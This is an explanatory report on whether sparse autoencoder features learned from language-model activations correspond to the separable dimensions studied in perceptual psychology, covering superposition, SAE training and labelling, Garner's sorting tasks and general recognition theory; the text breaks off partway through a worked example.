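# Whether Sparse Autoencoder Features Match the Dimensions People Can Separate

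## Sparse autoencoders and the features they learn

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It learns a long list of units, called features, and rebuilds the larger network's activity at each moment from a few of them. Each feature is then given a short description in ordinary words, so that people can interpret activity that would otherwise be just numbers.

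Suppose a model processes pictures of red triangles, red squares, blue triangles and blue squares. A person can sort them by colour or by shape, ignoring the other. An SAE trained on that model might learn one feature for "red" and another for "triangle", with both active on a red triangle, or it might learn a single feature for "red triangle". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives this example, crediting Wattenberg and Viégas, to show how a preference for few active features can favour the combined feature. Either set of features, or dictionary, can describe the pictures correctly, but only the one with separate features for colour and shape divides them as a person would. Researchers disagree about how often real SAEs find such divisions and how often they learn whichever features best satisfy the sparsity rule.

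### Activations as sums of directions

At each layer, a language model turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, one per neuron. For a layer with d neurons, this list is a d-dimensional vector, called the layer's activation on that token.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that such a vector is a weighted sum of directions, each standing for one property of the input. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write it as

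x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where aᵢ is a fixed direction and zᵢ measures how strongly property i is present. For the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", an example from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, the sum would include terms for tennis, for each player, for a championship match, for England and for a decisive victory. Almost every other term would be zero.

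Many papers use "feature" both for a property of the text and for a unit that an SAE learns. The question here is whether the two match, so this report uses "factor" for a property that varies in the inputs, such as colour, tense or sentiment, and "feature" only for what an SAE has learned.

Evidence for linear directions goes back to word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized the linear representation hypothesis in its present form. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish two versions in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The strong version, that every factor a network uses has a linear direction, has known counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The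 weak version is that at least some factors have linear directions, which is well supported but hard to refute.

An example in the same survey shows how much a probe's accuracy can depend on the choice of factor. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property off the activations) on a model that plays the board game Othello. Probes for "black stone" against "white stone" were only 62 to 75 percent accurate, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 percent. The model represented the board linearly, but in terms of "my" and "your" stones rather than the colors a human observer would have tried first.

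### More factors than neurons

A language model must keep track of far more factors than any layer has neurons. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network represents factors as directions that are only nearly at right angles, so they interfere with one another somewhat. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy network that had to compress five factors into two dimensions and then recover them. When the factors were usually present, the network stored only the two most important. As the factors became rarer, it began to store more than two.

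Rarity matters because it makes false readings easier to filter out. If five directions are spread evenly around a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart. When one factor is active at strength 1, the reading along a neighbouring direction is the cosine of 72 degrees, about 0.31, even if the neighbouring factor is absent. Subtracting 0.31 from each reading and setting negative results to zero removes the false reading, but it also weakens true ones. It fails when the factors on both sides of an absent one are active, because together they produce a false reading of 0.62, but this seldom happens if factors seldom occur together.

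Higher-dimensional spaces can hold many more factors. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k of m factors are on at once, a number of neurons proportional to k² log m is enough to store all m and read each one with a linear probe. Because this number grows with the logarithm of m, doubling the number of factors adds only a fixed number of neurons for a given k. Non-linear decoding needs even fewer neurons, roughly k log(m/k).

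Superposition also offered an explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons were the main reason the field turned to SAEs, but recent work has made them less convincing as evidence. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples in vision models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them, and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the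 Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. So neurons may well be more readable than people thought in 2023, but a full neuron-by-neuron account of one token gets longer as models grow.

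### Encoder, decoder and penalty

An SAE tries to run the weighted sum backwards. It starts with activation vectors alone, and must work out both a set of directions and how strongly each is present. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out the standard version, which in slightly simplified notation is

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

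The encoder subtracts a bias b from the activation vector x, multiplies the result by a matrix E with one row per feature, and adds a second bias c. ReLU then sets every negative number to zero. The resulting vector z gives how strongly each feature is active. The decoder multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction, a column of the matrix D, then sums the results and adds b to get the rebuilt vector x̂.

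Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the sizes of all the feature activations (their L1 norm) and multiplies the total by a constant λ that the researcher picks. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that the penalty is needed because an SAE could otherwise reproduce its input without untangling anything.

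Suppose a layer has two neurons, an SAE has three features, and the biases are zero. When the model processes a red triangle, the layer's activation is (2.7, 1.6).

| Feature | Direction (decoder) | Encoder row | Before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) | 2.7 − 1.2 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| triangle | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| blue | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0.75) | −2.7 + 1.2 = −1.5 | 0 |

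The decoder computes 1.5 × (1, 0) + 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 1.6), which matches the input exactly. Three features fit into two dimensions because red and blue never occur together, so their directions can be opposite. The encoder row for "red" differs from the direction for "red" because the "triangle" direction partly overlaps with the "red" direction, and the encoder has to subtract that overlap.

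Two features are active on this input. The average of that count over many inputs is L0, and a lower L0 means a sparser description. Researchers want a low L0, but a count changes in jumps and training by small adjustments needs a smooth quantity, so they use L1 as an imperfect substitute. With λ at 0.32, the exact reconstruction above has zero error and a penalty of 0.32 × 3.5 = 1.12. Reducing both active features by 0.1 makes the reconstruction slightly wrong, at (2.54, 1.52). The error rises to 0.032 and the penalty falls to 1.056, so the total falls from 1.12 to 1.088. Training therefore settles on activations that are slightly too weak, without lowering L0.

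Gao and colleagues avoid this with a top-k rule. Their encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active features directly and needs no penalty. Neither rule is defined in terms of colour or shape. A fourth feature pointing along (2.7, 1.6) would rebuild the red triangle with one active unit instead of two.

A dictionary's width is the number of features it contains. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations. Peng and colleagues compare an SAE to a language, where width is the size of the vocabulary and the number of active features is the length of a description.

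Even a very wide SAE loses information. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10 percent as much computing power. Better reconstruction would not by itself mean better features. They point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each activation its own feature, but those features would be uninformative.

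### From feature to label

Training a sparse autoencoder produces directions and activations but doesn't name the features. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect passages on which the feature is active, and look for what the passages have in common. When there are millions of features, researchers have to use a language model for this last step.

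Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a widely used procedure for labelling features. They recorded feature activations over 10 million tokens. For each feature, they gave a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and asked for a concise description. One feature was active on "will return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and its label describes directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

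A feature's label depends on which passages it is based on. When Paulo and colleagues used only the passages that activated a feature most strongly, they got concise, specific labels that missed much of the feature's weaker activity. Passages from the whole range of activation gave broader labels, which were sometimes too broad to be informative.

A second step scores the label by testing whether someone who knows only the label can predict when the feature activates. In the older method, simulation, a language model guesses how strongly the feature fires on each token, and the guesses are correlated with the true values. Paulo and colleagues introduced tests that need less compute. In detection, the scoring model reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens highlighted and judges whether the highlights are in the right place.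 When they compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels, the agreement was decent but well short of making the two interchangeable. Fuzzing agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

All of these tests concern the inputs that activate a feature. Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. For such cases they use steering, which means changing the feature's activation while the model writes, and test whether the label fits the altered text.

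Checking labels costs more than writing them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), labels for 540 features cost about 50 dollars, 45 of them for scoring. Newer methods put even more work into checking. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, have an agent propose competing labels and write prompts to tell them apart, and report better labels than a single attempt gives. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has two language models test each other's labels, partly on passages where the feature is inactive but one with a similar direction is active. The coloured shapes need this kind of comparison, because the label "triangle" would pass easily on a feature for red triangles if the inactive examples were all random pictures of something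 else, but would fail if they included blue triangles.

### One feature, one concept

Researchers hoped that each feature would stand for one thing. The title of Bricken and colleagues' paper comes from "monosemantic", which means having a single meaning. They wanted to describe when each feature is active and how changing it affects later layers, and they wanted the features together to account for a good part of what the layer does. Some results came close to this ideal. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they increased its activation, the model's answers shifted toward the topic of the bridge.

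Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", though they thought that finding similar features in different models favoured the first view. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at decomposing networks into interpretable components, but has shifted over the past year towards research with nearer-term uses in safety.

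The phrase "one feature, one concept" also leaves open what counts as one concept. *Position* (2025) defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, but this definition doesn't specify whether "red triangle" should count as a single concept. If it does, a feature that fires only on red triangles qualifies, just as a feature for "red" does.

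## Separable and integral dimensions in psychology

Whether "red triangle" is one concept or two depends partly on how people perceive it, and psychologists have studied such questions experimentally since the 1950s. They call a factor with a range of values, such as size or loudness, a dimension. Colour and shape are separable dimensions, because people can attend to one with little interference from the other. The brightness and saturation (vividness) of a patch of colour are integral dimensions, which people perceive together, so variation in one disturbs judgements of the other.

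*The Many Faces of Garner Interference* (Burns, 2014) traces the distinction to a disagreement about how people judge similarity. In 1950 Attneave had people judge parallelograms that varied in size, tilt and colour, and found that adding up the differences on each dimension best predicted how different two of them seemed. In 1958 Torgerson reported that judgements of colour chips varying in brightness and saturation followed straight-line distance instead. Shepard suggested in 1964 that each rule applied to a different kind of dimension, and that the difference would show in how people talk. Someone comparing two parallelograms will mention size and tilt, while someone comparing two colours might name a single difference, such as "warmer" or "pinker", even though the experimenter changed two things.

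Shepard called the two kinds of dimension "analyzable" and "unitary". Lockhead (1966), in *Effects of dimensional redundancy on visual discrimination*, preferred "integral" because people can pick out the brightness of a colour chip, so it is odd to call brightness unanalyzable. Garner later introduced the term "separable". Hyman and Well (1967) pointed out that the definition was circular, since researchers called dimensions analyzable because the adding rule fitted, then explained the fit by saying that the dimensions were analyzable. To avoid this circularity, Garner and Felfoldy (1970) required several different kinds of test to agree. Algom and Fitousi, in *Half a century of research on garner interference and the separability-integrality distinction*, credit Garner with the definition that the field has settled on.

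### Garner's sorting task

Most researchers who use Garner's tests rely on a speeded sorting task. In the earlier example of the red triangle, red square, blue triangle and blue square, a person would sort a shuffled deck by colour as fast as possible. In the baseline condition only colour varies, so the deck might contain red triangles and blue triangles. In the correlated condition shape varies with colour, so every red card is a triangle and every blue card is a square. In the orthogonal condition the deck contains all four kinds of card, and the person has to ignore shape. The experimenter then repeats all three conditions with shape as the relevant dimension.

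If people are faster in the correlated condition than at baseline, they have used a second dimension they didn't need. Psychologists call this a redundancy gain. If people are slower in the orthogonal condition than at baseline, they have failed to ignore the irrelevant dimension, which is called Garner interference. Integral dimensions should produce both effects, and separable dimensions should produce neither. By 1976 Garner had added two mixed patterns.

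| Correlated condition | Orthogonal condition | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as baseline | Same as baseline | Separable | Brightness of one colour chip, saturation of another |
| Faster | Slower for both dimensions | Integral | Brightness and saturation of a single chip |
| Same as baseline | Slower for both dimensions | Configural | Directions of two parentheses |
| Faster | Slower for one dimension only | Asymmetric | Pitch and consonant of a spoken syllable |

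The colour chips in the table are from Garner and Felfoldy's experiments. Putting the same dimensions on two separate chips instead of one removed both the interference and the gain.

*Effects of redundancy on speeded classification of integral and nonintegral stimuli* (Schumann and Wang, 1980) reports sorting times for a harder version of the task. People sorted decks of 32 cards, made up of four kinds, into two piles of two kinds each. In the baseline deck, the four kinds differed on only one dimension. In the other three decks, a second dimension also varied, and each level of the first was always paired with a particular level of the second. In the "linear" deck, both dimensions rose together. In the "rectangular" deck, cards that belonged in the same pile were similar to one another and very different from the rest. In the "square" deck, cards that belonged in the same pile were nearly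 as different from each other as from cards in the other pile.

| Sorting by | Second dimension | Baseline | Linear | Rectangular | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle size | Angle of the circle's diameter | 17.68 s | 17.82 s | 17.33 s | 17.09 s |
| Saturation | Brightness | 28.79 s | 22.72 s | 19.45 s | 22.84 s |
| Brightness | Saturation | 24.78 s | 22.95 s | 19.18 s | 20.53 s |

The angle of the diameter made no reliable difference to people sorting circles by size. With brightness as a redundant cue, people sorting by saturation finished each deck about six seconds faster in the linear arrangement and more than nine seconds faster in the rectangular one. These times measure only the redundancy gain, because Schumann and Wang didn't run an orthogonal condition.

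People sorted the square deck faster than the baseline deck, although it should have been slow if they sorted integral stimuli purely by overall similarity. Many participants said they had named the colours and sorted them by verbal rules, so sorting times may reflect strategy as well as perception.

People might also sort the orthogonal deck more slowly because it contains four kinds of card to confuse, while the baseline deck contains two. Burns tested this explanation in *Garner Interference Is Not Solely Driven By Stimulus Uncertainty* and concluded that it doesn't account for all of the slowing. A redundancy gain is also weaker evidence of integrality than it seems. Ashby and Townsend, whose general recognition theory models perception and decision separately, argued that a sensible person would use a helpful second dimension even if the two were perfectly separable. In *Classifying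 integral stimuli*, Lockhead and King (1977) could predict sorting speed from how similar the stimuli were, and warned that common definitions of integrality are confounded with similarity.

### Grouping and learning

Some other tests don't depend on speed. In one of them, free classification, people group stimuli however they like. Suppose card A has size 3 and lightness 3, card B has size 4 and lightness 4, and card C has size 3 and lightness 8. Someone who goes by overall similarity will put A with B, since they differ a little on each dimension, while someone who goes by dimensions will put A with C, because they are exactly the same size. Handel and Imai used sets like this in 1972, and Burns reports that people usually grouped by overall similarity when the dimensions were brightness and saturation, and by a shared value when the dimensions were size and lightness.

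People also differ in which separable dimension they prefer. When Imai and Garner had people classify pairs of dots that varied in position, distance apart and orientation, about half consistently used distance and the other half used orientation. Almost nobody used position, though the experimenters had made the dimensions equally easy to discriminate. With integral dimensions, Garner instead expected people to choose whichever was easier to discriminate, and to split about evenly if neither was.

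Another test is how easily people learn to attend to the dimensions that matter. In 1961 Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had people learn to divide eight items into two categories. The items varied in shape, colour and size, with two values of each. In their problem II, black squares and white triangles belonged to one category, white squares and black triangles belonged to the other, and size was irrelevant. In problem IV all three dimensions mattered, but the items within each category resembled one another. People found II easier than IV, apparently because they learned to ignore size. If they had relied on overall similarity, IV should have been easier.

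Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, gave the same problems to 288 students, but with colours that varied in hue, brightness and saturation. With these colours, the students made more errors on II than on IV. A model of category learning reproduced the order of difficulty of all six problems in the set, and it fitted best when its rate of learning to shift attention between dimensions was zero. However, the comparison is with earlier experiments in which people learned every problem faster, so the colours may also have been harder to tell apart.

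Even separable dimensions don't always make problem II easier than problem IV. Sanborn, Heller and colleagues (2021), in *REFRESH*, cite an experiment with shape, size and colour, every pair of which is separable. Problem II was reliably easier than problem IV only when size and colour were relevant and shape was not.

### City-block and Euclidean distance

The disagreement between Attneave and Torgerson concerned how differences on two dimensions combine. Researchers usually study this with multidimensional scaling, a method that turns similarity judgements into a map on which similar stimuli are close together. If two stimuli differ by Δx on one dimension and Δy on the other, the Minkowski formula gives the distance between them as

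d = (|Δx|^r + |Δy|^r)^(1/r)

where the researcher chooses r to fit the judgements. With r = 1 this is city-block distance, the length of a walk along streets that meet at right angles. With r = 2 it is Euclidean distance, the length of a straight line. For stimuli that differ by 3 units on one dimension and 4 on the other,

city-block: 3 + 4 = 7

Euclidean: √(3² + 4²) = √25 = 5

Suppose we now rotate the axes so that one runs straight from the first stimulus to the second. The differences become 5 and 0. The Euclidean distance is still 5, but the city-block distance drops from 7 to 5. City-block distance therefore depends on which axes are used, while Euclidean distance is the same for any pair at right angles. This is why psychologists associate the city-block rule with separable dimensions and the Euclidean rule with integral ones.

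Pigeons show the same contrast. For *Integrality/Separability of Stimulus Dimensions and Multidimensional Generalization in Pigeons* (2010), Soto and Wasserman trained eight pigeons to peck at one image and then measured how much they pecked at others. Four birds saw circles that varied in size and in the tilt of a line through them. The other four saw an airplane rotated about two axes. The analysis assumes that pecking falls off exponentially with distance. If a change in size alone cut pecking to 50 percent and a change in tilt alone cut it to 40 percent, the city-block rule would predict 20 percent after both changes, and the Euclidean rule would predict about 32 percent. The city-block rule fitted the results better for the circles, and the Euclidean rule fitted them better for the airplane.

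With separable dimensions, similarity can fail to behave like distance. On a map, two places that are both close to a third can't be very far from each other. Similarity judgements can break this rule when people attend to different dimensions in different comparisons. In Tversky's example, Jamaica was similar to Cuba in location and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, but Jamaica was not similar to Russia. Shepard suggested drawing a separate map for each state of attention.

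### Standard pairs and hard cases

Standard examples of separable pairs are colour and shape, size and colour, the size and tilt of a parallelogram, and the shape and number of objects on a card. Standard integral pairs are brightness and saturation, hue and saturation, and the pitch and loudness of a tone. A dimension is separable or integral only in relation to another dimension. Hue, for example, is separable from size but integral with saturation.

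Garner proposed in 1970 that integral dimensions are ones that can't exist without each other in a stimulus. For example, a colour can't have brightness without some level of saturation. This can't be sufficient to make dimensions integral, because every parallelogram has both a size and a tilt, and people separate those easily. But the proposal does fit one asymmetric case. People can judge the pitch of a syllable while its consonant varies, but variation in pitch interferes with judging the consonant, which always comes with some pitch when spoken, even though a tone can have pitch without a consonant.

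The parentheses in the table pose a different problem. Pomerantz and Garner had people judge which way the left or the right parenthesis faced in the four combinations "((", "()", ")(" and "))". People couldn't ignore the other parenthesis, but they did no better when the two varied together. They were quickest whenever they had to tell "()" from something else, probably because they saw it as a closed shape. Pomerantz and Garner varied two dimensions, but people may have been responding to a third that existed only in the combination.

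Turning a face upside down can change how its dimensions interact. In a study described by Burns, Amishav and Kimchi varied the features of a face (eyes, nose and mouth) and the spacing between them. In upright faces, each interfered with judgements of the other. In inverted faces, spacing no longer affected judgements of features, though features still affected judgements of spacing. In both orientations, people could attend to the eyes without interference from the mouth, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people perceive a face as one indivisible whole.

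Shepard already suspected that his two kinds of dimension were ends of a continuum, and the distance formula allows intermediate values of r. With r = 1.5, the stimuli that differ by 3 units on one dimension and 4 on the other are about 5.6 apart. Blunden, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions*, note that many supposedly integral dimensions fit best with a value between 1 and 2, and that the converging tests don't always agree.

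### Do integral dimensions have axes?

If any pair of axes describes an integral space equally well, then "brightness" and "saturation" may be convenient for the experimenter but mean little to the perceiver. Garner wrote that integral dimensions are "not really perceived as dimensions at all". Cheng and Pachella went further, arguing that apparent integrality might arise because experimenters had varied the wrong dimensions. Someone who perceives two dimensions separately would still show interference if each of the experimenter's axes mixed the two.

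Grau and Kemler Nelson (1988), in *The Distinction Between Integral And Separable Dimensions*, tested this with the pitch and loudness of tones. They first scaled the tones so that a given pitch would sound the same at any loudness, and a given loudness the same at any pitch. Pitch and loudness then met every test of integrality: a redundancy gain, interference, grouping by overall similarity and a better fit to Euclidean distance. Next they rotated the axes, so that people had to sort by mixtures of pitch and loudness. Some rotation should have reduced the interference if the original axes were wrong, but if anything, interference increased. It was also greater when the tones varied in "volume" and "brightness", another way of describing the same sounds. They concluded that pitch and loudness are psychologically real dimensions, even though people process them as a unit.

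Similarly, Foard and Kemler Nelson found in 1984 that practice at sorting colours by saturation or by brightness carried over to new colours, but practice at sorting along an axis halfway between the two did not. Melara and colleagues took such privileged axes as a challenge to the idea that people process these dimensions holistically. Kemler Nelson (1993), in *Processing Integral Dimensions*, replied that they had interpreted the evidence too narrowly, and that a pair of dimensions can be real and still integral. On her account, people perceive the whole first, and any analysis into dimensions is secondary.

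Jones and Goldstone, in *The Structure of Integral Dimensions* (2013), start from the opposite assumption, that rotating an integral space makes no psychological difference. They wanted to know whether such a space has even the geometry that rotation preserves, such as definite angles between lines. It might instead be like rubber, where stretching can change the angle between any two lines and preserves only each point's neighbours. In that case, it makes no sense to say that saturation is at right angles to brightness.

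Their experiments build on a training method that Goldstone and Steyvers introduced in 2001. Goldstone and Steyvers arranged 16 stimuli, either colours or computer-blended faces, in a circle within a two-dimensional integral space. People learned to divide the stimuli into two categories along a straight line through the circle, and then had to learn a new line, turned by either 45 or 90 degrees. They did better after the 90-degree turn, even though it leaves only half of the stimuli on the same side as before, while the 45-degree turn leaves about three-quarters. Goldstone and Steyvers proposed that training had taught people two dimensions, the one they needed and a second one to ignore, and that the 90-degree line depended on the second.

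In a circle of stimuli, the second dimension is both at right angles to the first and uncorrelated with it. Jones and Goldstone separated these properties by arranging the stimuli in a tilted ellipse. For instance, if the brighter colours in a set also tend to be more saturated, saturation is at right angles to brightness but correlated with it. In all three experiments, the results favoured the dimension at right angles, which supports the metal sheet analogy over the rubber sheet one.

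This still leaves open whether some directions on the sheet are special. Grau and Kemler Nelson tested that more directly with rotations, and their results suggest that some directions are special for pitch and loudness. Jones and Goldstone's result also matters for SAEs, because it shows that people won't necessarily learn to treat two factors as separate dimensions even if the factors are statistically independent in a set of inputs.

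### Learning to separate dimensions

Goldstone and Steyvers did not check whether their trained participants would pass Garner's tests. Soto and Ashby (2015), in *Categorization training increases the perceptual separability of novel dimensions*, did this with dimensions that were new to their participants. Participants who had first learned to categorize the stimuli showed less Garner interference than those who had not. In a second experiment, they used a model to distinguish changes in perception from changes in how people decide, and also found that training made the category-relevant dimension more separable.

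Training doesn't always work. Op de Beeck and colleagues found no such effect with abstract blobs. Hockema and colleagues later produced one with blobs by starting people on the easiest items and gradually making the task harder. Practice may also have the opposite effect, since Blunden and colleagues cite suggestions that separable dimensions can become integral over time.

Longer experience seems to matter too. Burns and Shepp (1988) found that colour experts could attend selectively to at least some colour dimensions more easily than other people could. Age also matters. Given objects that vary in size and colour, young children tend to group them by overall similarity, and grouping by a single dimension becomes more common as they get older. Smith and Kemler (1977) proposed that dimensions which are separable for adults may be integral for young children. But Soto and Ashby point out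 that children's control of attention also improves with age, so the change in grouping needn't mean that the dimensions themselves have become more separable.

Sanborn and colleagues suggest that separable dimensions might come from experience with categories. They measured the features of natural categories and found that the variation within them tends to line up with dimensions that psychologists have found to be separable, such as shape and colour. They then built a model that begins with no special dimensions and learns only what kinds of clusters are likely. After experience with categories like these, it favoured the same dimensions as people do. A lifetime of sorting things into categories could therefore be enough to produce separable dimensions, but the model isn't direct evidence that people acquire them this way.

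Adults can process even the same stimuli differently. Blunden and colleagues had 16 people categorize blended faces like those Goldstone and Steyvers had used, and analysed each person's full range of response times. Some participants pooled the information from both dimensions before deciding, while others processed the dimensions in parallel and responded as soon as one was enough to determine the answer. A group average would have hidden this difference. Soto and Ashby note that instructions can also change the results, probably by changing how people decide rather than what they perceive.

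Whether people can separate two factors therefore depends on who they are, what training they have had and what task they are doing. This affects which SAE features count as combined. A feature for "red triangle" combines colour and shape, which most adults can easily attend to one at a time. A feature for "bright, vivid red" combines brightness and saturation, which the same adults have trouble separating, though a colour expert might reasonably expect two features.

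## Kinds of independence and how to test for them in a network

Garner's tests define separability by how people perform on a task, mainly how fast they respond. SAE features have no reaction times, so testing them for separability requires a definition that doesn't depend on them. *Varieties of perceptual independence* (Ashby and Townsend, 1986) gives one in general recognition theory, which describes perception with probability distributions. Much of the theory carries over to SAE features because researchers can measure the distribution of a feature's activations directly.

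### Separability in perception and in decisions

General recognition theory assumes that perception is noisy, so the same red triangle looks slightly different each time someone sees it. Each look produces a point (x, y), where x is how red the triangle seems and y is how pointed it seems. Many looks produce a cloud of points with distribution f(x, y). The distribution of x alone is g(x), and the distribution of y alone is h(y).

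Colour is perceptually separable from shape if the perceived colour has the same distribution whatever the shape:

g(x | red triangle) = g(x | red square)

g(x | blue triangle) = g(x | blue square)

for every value of x. If red triangles averaged 9 on a ten-point scale of redness and red squares averaged 7, perceptual separability would fail. It can also hold in one direction only. Red might look the same on every shape, while triangles look more pointed in red than in blue.

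Perceptual independence concerns one picture at a time. It holds for the red triangle if

f(x, y | red triangle) = g(x | red triangle) × h(y | red triangle)

and it fails if the triangle tends to look more pointed on the occasions when it looks redder. If the cloud of points follows a normal distribution, as most applications of the theory assume, perceptual independence amounts to a correlation of zero. Colour can be perceptually separable from shape without being perceptually independent of it, because red triangles and red squares can look equally red overall even if redness and pointedness rise and fall together from one look to the next.

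Decisional separability concerns what people do with their impressions. Suppose someone follows the rule

answer "red" if x > c

Decisional separability holds if the threshold c is the same for every value of y. Someone who expects triangles to be red might use a threshold of 4 for pointed pictures and 6 for the rest. They would then call triangles red more often than squares, even if both looked equally red to them.

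An experimenter sees only people's answers, which depend on both perception and decision. In the standard experiment, each dimension has two levels, and people identify each stimulus's level on both dimensions. As Ashby and Soto explain in *Multidimensional Signal Detection Theory*, Silbert and Thomas proved in 2013 that this design can't test decisional separability. For any model with two straight decision boundaries that violate decisional separability, there is another model that satisfies it and predicts exactly the same answers. Using three levels of each dimension usually solves the problem, but people then have to remember nine stimuli and nine responses, which usually takes several sessions (Soto, Zheng and colleagues, 2017, *Testing Separability and Independence of Perceptual Dimensions with General Recognition Theory*). With a network, researchers can read the activations directly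 instead of inferring them from answers.

### Statistical independence and reducible features

All three definitions describe a perceiver. Statistical independence describes a set of inputs. Colour and shape are statistically independent in a set of pictures if

P(red and triangle) = P(red) × P(triangle)

and likewise for the other combinations. Suppose a set of 100 pictures contains 40 red triangles, 10 red squares, 10 blue triangles and 40 blue squares. Half the pictures are red and half are triangles, so independence would require 25 red triangles. Colour and shape are strongly correlated in this set, but someone looking at the pictures could still see the same red on both shapes.

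Gender and emotion are correlated in real faces, since women smile more than men. People also associate anger with male faces and happiness with female ones. In *Stereotypical Processing of Emotional Faces*, Fitousi (2021) had 28 students sort faces by gender or by emotion, and found no Garner interference in either task. But when the students sorted by emotion, they were faster with angry men than with angry women, and faster in blocks where the faces fitted the stereotype than in blocks where they didn't. Further experiments based on general recognition theory found biases in both perception and decision. So people can ignore one of two correlated factors, but a lack of Garner interference doesn't rule out every kind of interaction.

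The reverse also happens. In Garner's orthogonal condition, brightness and saturation are statistically independent, but they still interfere with each other.

In work on language models, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, use "separable" in a statistical sense. By a "feature" they mean a function that assigns a point in one or more dimensions to each input for which it is active, rather than a unit of an SAE. They call such a function reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions. In the separable case, the parts are statistically independent:

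p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b)

In a mixture, the parts are never active together. The paper's examples are the latitude and longitude of place names, which might be separable, and dog breeds, which might be a mixture because a dog is normally described as a single breed.

Real activations rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues also define a score for each. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b across all rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of active inputs that fall close to zero along any one direction.

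Both scores depend on the inputs. Suppose a network places the four coloured shapes at the corners of a square, with colour along one side and shape along the other. If the four pictures are equally common, the separability index is zero. With the 40, 10, 10 and 40 pictures above, it is about 0.28 bits, although the network represents each picture exactly as before.

The square also shows that a reducible representation can split in more than one way. If the axes run along its diagonals, one part distinguishes red triangles from blue squares, the other distinguishes red squares from blue triangles, and the two are never active together. That meets the mixture condition, so the definition allows a split into colour and shape or into combinations of the two. Activations in a real network won't form four exact points, but reducibility alone still doesn't establish that the parts are the ones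 people would choose.

Rotations are also limited because they keep axes at right angles, and a network may store two factors along directions that aren't perpendicular. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) tested networks that received evidence about colour and motion together and had to report whichever one a context signal indicated. More general linear maps, which can also stretch and skew the space, revealed parts that served one judgement and not the other, while single units and rotations did not.

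SAEs aren't limited to rotations either. In the earlier worked example, the encoder corrected for the overlap between the directions for "red" and "triangle". Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, similarly find that how much two features interfere depends on how often they are active together and how the encoder works, as well as on the angle between their directions.

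### A colour readout that works on only one shape

If a linear probe, or readout, can classify pictures as red or blue, the two classes are linearly separable, meaning a flat boundary can divide them. Linear separability is much weaker than perceptual separability. Suppose a layer has four neurons, each responding to only one of the pictures.

| Picture | Activation |
|---|---|
| Red triangle | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
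| Red square | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Blue triangle | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Blue square | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

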